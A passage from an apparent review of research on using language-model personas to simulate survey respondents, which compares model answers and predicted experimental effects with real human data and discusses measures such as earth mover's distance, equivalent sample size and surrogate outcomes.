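Some of Suchecki and Florès' own results don't fit the explanation based on closeness in meaning. Gemini overreacts most, relative to people, on the question about trust in other people, where the leading attributes are country and household income, neither of which is close to trust in meaning. When GPT-5-mini's top three attributes were removed, the explained variance was still 0.23, more than the full set explains in people. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the explained variance rose when the attributes for equal treatment and understanding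 different people were removed. Suchecki and Florès also judged closeness without measuring it numerically. Closeness seems to explain which attribute dominates better than it explains how much of the answer the attributes decide in total.

The kind of task may also matter. According to *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), earlier work found that personas have a limited effect on how models label material they are given, but explain a sizeable share of the variance in how models describe themselves in character. A model labeling a photograph can judge the photograph itself, but a model asked about its persona's worries has to draw on the persona's description.

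Which attribute looks important also depends on whether the analysis compares individuals or country averages. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the same round of the European Social Survey with two small open models and no personal values in the prompt. In an experiment with one of them, adding the country's name to a description with only gender, age and birth year raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Richer profiles brought no consistent gain. This is compatible with the small role of country in GPT-5-mini's answers, because averaging over 685 people per country removes most of the differences between individuals, where values have their effect, and leaves mainly the effect of the country's name.

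A direct test of closeness would use one model for both tasks. For the photographs, some personas would have an attribute close to the subject, such as being bothered by litter, and others a remote one, such as caring about tradition. For the survey questions, the researcher would pair close and remote values in the same way and shuffle their position in the prompt. She would calculate *E* separately for each picture and question, and ask human raters to report the same attributes. If closeness is the explanation, *E* should be well above the human figure for close attributes in both tasks, and near or below it for remote ones.

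## Checking persona answers against the people described

Attributes can account for a realistic share of the variation in persona answers and still shift those answers in the wrong direction. To check for this, researchers have to compare the answers with those of real people. They can compare a group's average, the full spread of its answers, or the answers of individuals. Suppose four 71-year-old women rate their worry about climate change from 1 to 5, and four hypothetical models each play all four women.

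| | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Woman 3 | Woman 4 | Average | Average error per woman | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | | |
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

Model A gets little right except the average. Model B gets both the average and the spread right but assigns the answers to the wrong women. Model C ranks the women perfectly but rates each of them a point less worried than she is. Model D comes closest to the individual women but never answers 2 or 5, so its users would think that old women hardly disagree about the climate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) also warn, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, that a simulation can predict individuals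 well and still compress the variation between them.

### Scoring the spread of answers

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the spread of answers from 23 open models with that of real groups. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, each on a five-point scale. Several people of known gender, age, race and education had already rated each text. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five options, first without a profile and then with a profile of one or two attributes, and compared both sets of probabilities with the ratings of people who fitted the profile.

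Their score uses the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Lutz and colleagues used. Let *P*ₖ be the model's total probability for the first *k* options, and *Q*ₖ the share of people who chose one of them. For five options,

EMD = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|

*s* = 1 − EMD/4.

The distance is measured in steps of the scale. It reaches 4 when the model and the people answer at opposite ends, so *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

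One of the Reddit comments attacks politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Of four men, two chose the second of five options, which run from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and two chose the third. Of four women, two chose the first, one the third and one the last. With a man's profile, Llama 70B gave the five options probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01. The running totals over the first four options are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 for the model and 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men. The differences add up to 0.35, so *s* is 0.91. With a woman's profile, the model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 0.84, and *s* is only 0.67.

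To tell whether the profiles helped, we need to compare these scores with the score of the answer given without a profile, which we can calculate from the published probabilities.

| Compared with | Distance, no profile | Distance, matching profile | Score, no profile | Score, matching profile | Gain (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four men | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.155 |
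| The four women | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.038 |

Both profiles brought the model's distribution of answers closer to that of the group described, but the man's profile helped four times as much. If the options count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the men and the women both average 0.375. The woman's profile moved the model's average from 0.62 to 0.05, which is further from the women's, even though its distribution as a whole came slightly closer to theirs. A researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that this profile made the model's answers less like the women's. Four raters per group are far too few to support a conclusion from one comment, so the study relies on averages over thousands of texts.

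### Which groups a profile helps

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters most closely. They matched men and women about equally well. Eleven of the 23 were base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The base models' scores were on average 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters, compared with a gap of 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models.

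Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models but only five of the 12 instruction-tuned ones. In the instruction-tuned models, profiles moved the answers closer to those of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. Most of the effects were small. The largest average loss for a single attribute was 0.033 (about an eighth of a step on the scale), for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women, about a third of a step. On politeness, profiles caused no loss for any of these groups.

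Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help with majority groups and hurt with minority groups, by which they mean groups disadvantaged by known biases in language models. The results for education don't fit this conclusion well, since profiles helped with raters who had at most a high-school education and hurt with those who had a graduate degree.

A score can also improve even if the model knows nothing about the group. Without a profile, the models rated the emails much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58). Profiles tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match even for groups that rated emails lower than other people did. A similar increase in offensiveness ratings moved the instruction-tuned models further from the human ratings.

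Subtracting the shift one profile causes from the shift another causes removes any shift common to both. The table shows this difference for Black and White profiles, calculated from the published averages on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Black minus White | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
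| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

On offensiveness, the base models get the contrast nearly right, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerate it by half. This supports Occhipinti and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning is a source of the harm. But the instruction-tuned models are more accurate on intimacy, and both kinds get the direction wrong on politeness. The base models also matched people less well before a profile was added, so a profile had more general error to correct. Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of the harm on offensiveness, but there is only weak evidence that it causes harm more generally.

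### Flattened groups

Multiple-choice answers can hide how alike the personas are, so Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked for free text in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 people to answer questions about subjects such as immigration and life in America, and had four models from 2023 answer as members of 16 groups, 100 times per question. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Non-binary personas often wrote that others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary participants also wrote about disagreements over who counts as non-binary.

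Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4 the text became incoherent, and its meaning still varied less than that of people's answers.

Some participants also wrote as members of groups to which they didn't belong. The models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision often resembled these imitations more than the groups' own answers. In one case, GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, said it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues argue that the resemblance arises because text rarely states who wrote it, so text that names a group is often by outsiders. Replacing the group label in the prompt with a name typical of the group brought the answers for Black men and women closer to the groups' own in most cases.

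Their explanation for the flattening, that models learn to produce likely text and so neglect rarer views, is less convincing. A model does best on the training objective they describe when it gives every continuation its true probability, including the rare ones. The real cause may be instruction tuning, which all four models had been through. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models divided their probability among the five options, from 0 for a single option to 1 for an even split. The average was 0.92 for base models and 0.27 for instruction-tuned ones.

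### Links between answers

Even a correct distribution of answers to every question doesn't show which answers go together, such as whether the people who support a fuel tax also support a meat tax. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested such links with ten groups from the World Values Survey, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with fine-tuning on Reddit posts by group members as ways to make Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer for a group.

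For every pair of questions, the researchers correlated the ten groups' average answers. A positive correlation means, for example, that groups that put more weight on family also tend to put more weight on authority. The researchers then checked whether the pairs with high correlations in people's answers also had high correlations in the model's answers.

Fine-tuning matched the distributions for single questions better than persona prompts did in eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts did slightly better on the links, but both methods nearly failed. The correlation between the model's pattern of links and the human one was 0.158 with persona prompts and 0.090 with fine-tuning, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. A researcher who checked only one question at a time would have picked the fine-tuned model without noticing that it missed nearly all of the human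 pattern of links.

The study used one small model, and the links it found are between group averages, not between one person's answers. Suchecki and Florès compared answers at the level of individual personas and found stronger correlations than among people's answers.

### Predicting single people

A digital twin is a persona built from a large amount of information about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms.

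| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's length. Random answers reach 0.63, so an accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others on an outcome have twins that also score higher. It can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

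Some studies instead correlate one person's answers with the twin's across many questions. This usually gives a much higher figure, because a twin that always gave the national average answer to each question would score well even though its answers would be the same for everyone.

The twins also matched people poorly as a group. Their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

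A good test of individual prediction needs a baseline without a language model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a lookup table that returns the most common real answer among people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, none of their four models beat the table. On values in 63 countries, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best predictor without a language model.

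Richer information has worked better in other studies. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey.

| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
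| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model both interviews and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between its accuracy with demographics alone and people's consistency with themselves. The standard deviation of its answers also rose from 70 to 87 percent of the human figure, and the average error in group means fell by half. But the extra information did not improve predictions in games played for real money, where predicting the sample's average choice for everyone was about as accurate as using any of the persona prompts.

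The twins and the interviews differ partly in how closely the information related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely repeated the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues tested the twins in new experiments on unrelated subjects. The newer model may also have helped, but they tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no version of the twins had a correlation above 0.232.

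Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, provide further evidence that the content of an interview matters. They interviewed 46 people about their lives and character and had GPT-5 predict their choices in 25 dilemmas. Its accuracy was 40.0 percent with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the majority's choice gave 40.7 percent. In 85 percent of the errors on multiple-choice dilemmas, a second model found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice. The transcripts did raise GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33 to 54 percent.

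The correlation between a model's predictions and individuals' answers may also come partly from differences between groups. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator's predictions correlated at 0.37 with people's answers in the whole sample, but only at 0.17 among conservatives, 0.29 among independents and 0.22 among liberals. Some of the 0.37 probably came from predicting how the political groups differ.

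### Where models get group comparisons right

Many uses require only a ranking. A survey team with more questions than space, for example, may need to know which ones will divide city from county residents, but can tolerate errors in the percentages. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues tested this with the Baltimore Area Survey in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). They gave GPT-4.1 the demographics and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 respondents. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model can't have memorized the results. The table shows how well the model's ranking of the questions matched the human one. The last column shows how well the rankings from two random halves of the real respondents matched each other.

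| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model ranked the questions by city–county difference and by employment difference about as well as the human data allow. The political ranking failed, but conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these local questions, so there was little to predict. The low figure for variance has no such explanation, because the human ranking was very reliable. The percentages can also be wrong when the ranking is good. For example, the model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but the real figure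 was 37.5 percent.

Models can often predict the direction in which a group's survey answers differ from those of the rest of its country. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national results of European opinion surveys and asked for the results of particular groups. On 382 real differences, they got the direction right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting a prediction equal to the national result as half right. A simple statistical model based on each group's past differences was right 77 percent of the time, so the language models' advantage was small. Imam's own fine-tuned model reached 84 percent, but he sells a product based on it.

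Simple estimates that don't use a model can be more accurate than persona answers. In Wang's study of the European Social Survey, the average of a country's neighbours was closer to the country's real level than the model's estimate on 41 of 42 questions. The correlation between simulated and real country averages was about 0.8 for trust in the police, parliament and the courts, but 0.44 for the median question. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individual answers was at most 0.03 in the main tests. On a smaller set of questions, it rose to 0.08 when the prompt named the ends of the answer scale in words. The countries whose averages the model matched best were not the ones whose individuals it predicted best.

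Low variance in a model's answers can help in estimating a group's average opinion, though it is a fault when the aim is to reproduce the group's spread. A few human raters give a noisy estimate of what the whole group thinks, even if they belong to it. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's steadier estimate can therefore be more accurate, as long as its bias is small enough.

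Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put a number on this by asking how many randomly chosen people would be as accurate as the model. If *G* is the average squared error of the model's predicted shares, and *V* the average squared error from asking one random person, the model is worth

*r* = *V*/*G*

respondents. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on polls conducted after their training. They estimated the percentages directly instead of playing individuals, but simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently better.

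For a subgroup such as young voters, the strongest model's estimate was as accurate as surveying 27 members of the group. Using the poll's overall result as the estimate was as accurate as surveying 15. When the prompt included that overall result, the model's estimate was as accurate as surveying 163. On a question that splits a group 60 to 40, this would reduce the model's typical error from about 9 percentage points to 4. However, the errors are very uneven across questions. On the older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so a researcher who needs the answer to one particular question still has to ask people.

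## Checking predicted effects against real experiments

Researchers also use personas to predict what a leaflet, a price or a policy would do to people. Let *Y*(1) be a person's answer after reading a leaflet and *Y*(0) the same person's answer without it. The average effect is

τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)],

and the effect for people with attributes *x* is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*].

An experiment can't show how the same person would answer both with and without a treatment, so it compares randomly assigned groups. A model can answer for the same persona under both conditions, in separate calls. Suppose the invented 71-year-old's climate worry averages 3.34 without a leaflet and 3.60 with it, over 100 runs each, while the 24-year-old's goes from 3.96 to 4.10. The predicted effects are 0.26 and 0.14. Each is uncertain by about 0.20, and the 0.12 gap between them by about 0.28, so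 the researcher needs many more runs. The comparison also assumes that the leaflet doesn't change the persona's unstated facts. She still needs an experiment with people to find out whether the prediction is right.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Li and Ji compared models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of 11 groups that received different climate interventions. For example, one group read that 99 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, and another wrote a letter for a child to read in 25 years. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which people could work to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

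Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) played every participant at a temperature of zero. The personas stated age, gender, country, education, household appliances, social standing, politics, and the person's own estimate of the scientific consensus. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. Each persona appeared only in its participant's condition, and Li and Ji calculated effects by comparing groups, as in the original experiment. They also predicted the answers with ordinary regressions on demographic and socioeconomic attributes. The table shows average errors in points, with effects measured separately for each country and intervention.

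| | Linear regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| One person's policy support | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| One person's tree planting | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Effect on belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effect on policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effect on tree planting | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

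Overall, the models' errors in predicting people's answers were 1.07 times as large as those of two kinds of regression, but their errors in predicting effects were 2.10 times as large.

How bad this is depends on which data the regressions were fitted to, and Li and Ji describe this in two different ways. Their methods section says they fitted a separate regression for each condition, so the regression for an intervention used data from people who had received it. A supplementary table says they pooled people from all conditions. In that case, a regression on demographics alone would predict almost no effect for any intervention, and the models' predictions would have been twice as far off as simply assuming that no intervention had an effect.

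The human effects are also noisy. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 per group. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured difference between two such groups will be off by about 2.5 points on average by chance, which is most of the regression's error of 3.0. The models' errors on belief are much larger, so noise alone doesn't explain them. But noise does weaken another of Li and Ji's results, a rank correlation of only 0.10 between a country's answer error and its effect error, because random errors in the measured effects push such a correlation towards zero.

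### Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers are

Researchers usually have to choose a prompt before they know any real effects. Li and Ji imitated this by comparing prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. The best prompt included six similar people's real answers with each persona. In the full test, it gave the most accurate answers in all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The larger errors are hard to explain, because the six people came from the persona's own country and condition, so the prompts contained real evidence about the effect.

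Another prompt had the model infer the person's environmental values and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but did not consistently improve the answers. Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two more climate experiments. In the 12-country experiment, the six examples cut the answer error from 28.1 to 21.1 points and the effect error from 26.5 to 19.3. The values prompt had the largest answer error, 29.7, but the smallest effect error, 4.3. In the 27-country experiment, the values prompt again had the largest answer error and the smallest effect error, though the differences were small.

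So choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers would have missed the one with the most accurate predicted effects every time, although choosing this way helped somewhat in the 12-country experiment. But a smaller effect error doesn't prove that the values prompt better reflects how the interventions work. When real effects are small, a prompt can reduce this error just by shrinking every predicted effect, which wouldn't help anyone choose between interventions.

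### Groups, edited messages and planted trees

A model's answers can be most accurate for one group while its predicted effects are most accurate for another. Claude's answers were 1.2 points more accurate for people who placed themselves high in society than for people who placed themselves low, but its effects were 3.9 points less accurate for the high group. Gemini showed the same reversal, with gaps of 1.4 points for answers and 1.6 points for effects. The largest gap was between political groups, where Claude's effect error was 9.4 points higher for people on the right than for people on the left. The other two models had political gaps below 2 points, which were statistically weak. Claude's answers were also less accurate for people on the right, but an auditor who checked only answers would have wrongly concluded that Claude was more accurate overall for people who placed themselves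 high in society.

Li and Ji next edited three of the interventions to test whether GPT-4o-mini's predictions depended on their content. One edit reworded the text, another removed its persuasive part, and a third reversed the argument. In the reversed version of the consensus message, 99 percent of climate scientists attribute the warming mainly to natural cycles. Nobody had shown these edited texts to people, so Li and Ji could check only whether the predictions moved in a sensible direction.

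The results for belief and policy support generally followed the expected pattern. Reversing the consensus message or a message about growing public concern reduced the model's overestimates by 2 to 4.5 points. The tree-planting results showed no such pattern. With the consensus message, the error fell by 0.4 points after the rewording, rose by 3.5 without the persuasive part, and fell by 1.3 when the argument was reversed.

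Li and Ji suggest that the model infers what people do from what they believe. The correlation between belief and tree planting was only 0.11 among the participants, but it was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and 0.75 with the values prompt. The model does exaggerate this link, but that can't be the main cause of the errors in the predicted effects, because the values prompt produced both the strongest link and the smallest errors. Telling the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately raised the error on tree planting for all three interventions, by 2.3 to 3.4 points.

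### How accurate answers can hide a wrong effect

If a model's average is off by *a*₁ with the treatment and by *a*₀ without it, its predicted effect is off by *a*₁ − *a*₀. Suppose real belief averages 70 without a message and 72 with it, an effect of 2 points. A model that predicts 60 and 62 is ten points too low both times but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 69 and 75 is much closer on both averages, but its predicted effect is 6 points, three times the real one.

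Such mistakes are even harder to see in the errors for individual people, because people differ from one another far more than a message changes them. The regression's average error of 15 points on belief corresponds to a spread of about 19 points around its predictions. Adding five points to the prediction for every treated person would raise the average error in that group only from about 15.2 to 15.7, but it would make the predicted effect five points too high, which is more than most leaflets are likely to change belief.

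Accurate averages do limit the error in the predicted effect, which can't exceed the sum of the errors in the two averages. But if each average is within three points of the truth, the predicted effect can still be off by as much as six points, a limit that is little use when the real effect is two points.

### Seventy American survey experiments

The best-known favourable result is older. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 pre-registered survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real ones, at least as good as the forecasts people made. (The adjusted figure of 0.91 in the introduction comes from a study of the same size by the same method.)

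The version since published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering results. But the predicted effects were too large, about twice the real ones according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper.

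This conflicts with Li and Ji's results less than it seems to, because correlation and average error measure different things. Suppose a model predicts double the real effect in every experiment. Its correlation with the real effects is 1, but its average error equals the average size of those effects, the same as if it had predicted zero every time. Someone could use the doubled predictions to pick the best message, but not to decide whether its effect justifies the cost of mailing it.

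The experiments also differed. Across 70 studies on different subjects, a model can raise its correlation by telling strong kinds of treatment from weak ones, whereas Li and Ji's 11 interventions all had the same purpose. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, and found correlations that were lower but still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The American samples averaged about 1,700 people per experiment, so the measured effects were less noisy than in Li and Ji's groups of 80. GPT-4 was also larger than the three models in the climate study, and it didn't have to predict what people in 62 countries would do. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

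Counting how many effects a model replicates is a weaker test than either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a large replication by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 studies. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher can simulate as many participants as she likes, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant.

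Differences in a treatment's effect between groups are even harder to predict. *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing, cites figures from the same project showing that GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions. An interaction is a difference between effects, such as when a leaflet works better on young people than on old people. Researchers look for interactions when they compare a treatment's effects on two personas.

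### How many human records a model is worth

An error of 15 points or a correlation of 0.85 doesn't tell a researcher whether to use the model or collect data. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure that does. They train an ordinary prediction program on more and more human records until it is as accurate as the language model. If *e*_N is the program's average error after training on *N* records and *e*_LLM is the model's, the model's equivalent sample size is

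*N*\* = min{*N* : *e*_N ≤ *e*_LLM}.

Bang and colleagues' measure concerned estimates of percentages, whereas this one concerns predictions about individuals.

Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play respondents to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. One detailed persona was a 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee, described by his education, health, religion, family and parents' schooling. The survey data came out in October 2024, after the model's training data ended. The study compared GPT-4 with a random forest and with a regression that drops unhelpful attributes (lasso for wages and logistic lasso for the other outcomes).

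| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Records needed, regression | Records needed, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

These are the lower ends of 95 percent confidence intervals, so the true numbers may be higher. The first and last rows show that GPT-4 made almost the same share of errors on smoking as on home ownership, but its predictions about smoking may have been worth no more than a single record. The likely reason is that few people smoke. If 12 percent did, predicting "no" for everyone would be wrong 12 percent of the time, and copying the answer of one randomly chosen person would be wrong 21 percent of the time. An error rate of 23 percent is poor on such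 a question, though it would be respectable on one that divides people more evenly.

The figure of 676 depends on the comparison program, since a better one needs fewer records. It also depends on the prompt and the attributes, so a researcher can't apply it to another study.

These four results concern outcomes, but Gao and colleagues also show how to extend the measure to effects. Good predictions under each condition aren't enough, for the reason given above, so they propose asking the model directly how much a treatment would change the outcome for a given persona. No real person reveals both outcomes, so the reply can't be scored against an observed effect, but it can be scored against a number constructed for each person that equals the effect on average. If a coin toss decides who gets the leaflet, one such number is 2*Y* for a person who got it and −2*Y* for a person who didn't. Among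 people with the same attributes, these numbers average to τ(*x*). They are extremely noisy for any one person, so comparing predicted effects takes far more data than comparing predicted answers.

### When model answers can stand in for human ones

A model that reproduced people's answers perfectly under every condition would also give the right effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) observe that this is unrealistic and ask what weaker condition would be enough to get the effects right. They work at Spotify, where an A/B test means showing two versions of something to randomly chosen users. Their theory comes from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome they care about, such as heart attacks.

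In their approach, the model's answer *Y*\* is a surrogate for the human answer *Y*. The researcher first collects both for a sample of people and learns what human answer to expect for each combination of attributes and model answer:

μ(*x*, *y*\*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Y*\* = *y*\*].

She then simulates the new experiment, converts every model answer with μ, and subtracts the average without the treatment from the average with it. The conversion corrects for answers that are too high, too extreme or on a different scale. This works only if two assumptions hold.

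*Surrogacy* requires the model's answer to capture the treatment's entire effect on the human answer. Once we know a person's attributes and the model's answer, learning whether the person got the leaflet must not help us predict that person's answer. A leaflet with a frightening photograph would break this assumption if the model read only the text.

*Comparability* requires the relationship between model and human answers to be the same in the new experiment as in the sample. It fails, for example, if a heatwave that came after the sample changed people's answers but not the model's.

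Even when both hold, random variation between runs shrinks the estimated effect. In the simplest case, the researcher recovers only a share

*R* = *V* / (*V* + σ²/*K*)

of the true effect, where *V* is the variance of the model's underlying average answers among people with the same attributes, σ² is the variance between runs of one prompt, and *K* is the number of runs she averages. If *V* is 0.1 and σ² is 0.5, a single run per persona recovers 17 percent of the effect, ten runs recover 67 percent and 50 runs recover 91 percent. This is a different reason for repeating runs from the usual one, because simulating more personas with one run each wouldn't remove the shrinkage.

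Persson and colleagues tried the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Question headlines lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. When asked to predict a typical user's clicks, GPT-4o-mini gave an effect of 0.045 points in the same direction, or 39 percent of the real one. Conversion with a simple linear μ raised the estimate to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods gave 0.072 and 0.079.

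Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible conversion closes the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the estimates are still only 62 and 68 percent of the human effect. Researchers also can't correct predictions simply by halving them all. GPT-4's effects were about twice too large in the American survey experiments, but for the headlines, halving would have made an effect that was already too small even smaller.

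A researcher can test surrogacy on past treatments by estimating μ from part of the human data, then checking whether the converted answers match the average human answer in the rest, both with and without the treatment. If μ is estimated well, a mismatch is evidence against surrogacy. A match is consistent with surrogacy for those treatments, but a new treatment may affect people in ways that the model's answers don't capture. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions are hardest to defend for treatments unlike anything tested before, which is where simulation would save the most.

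They therefore recommend weighing the cost of a small human pilot against the cost of a wrong decision. With *n* people in the pilot, the expected loss is

*L*(*n*) = *nc* + *N*ℓ · Pr(|estimate − τ| > κ),

where *c* is the cost per person in the pilot, *N* the number of people who would later receive the treatment, ℓ the loss per person from a wrong decision, and κ the smallest error that matters. For a leaflet going to a million homes, the second term is likely to dominate, and a pilot of several hundred people is cheap insurance.

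### A subgroup effect that isn't there

Researchers often show that a model matches people in one study and then trust it in another. Hullman and colleagues similarly conclude that this is reasonable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they require that the model hasn't seen the experiments in training and that its errors don't distort the quantity being estimated. They note that someone who could be sure of the second condition would hardly need the simulation.

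Even small errors can badly bias results if they are correlated with an attribute. The bias in a comparison of two groups is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other, so errors that cancel out overall can still bias the comparison. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced a bias of about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

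The same thing can happen to effects. In this invented example, a leaflet raises worry about climate change by 0.2 points at both ages.

| | Without leaflet | With leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real women of 24 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Real women of 71 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Personas of 24 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Personas of 71 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

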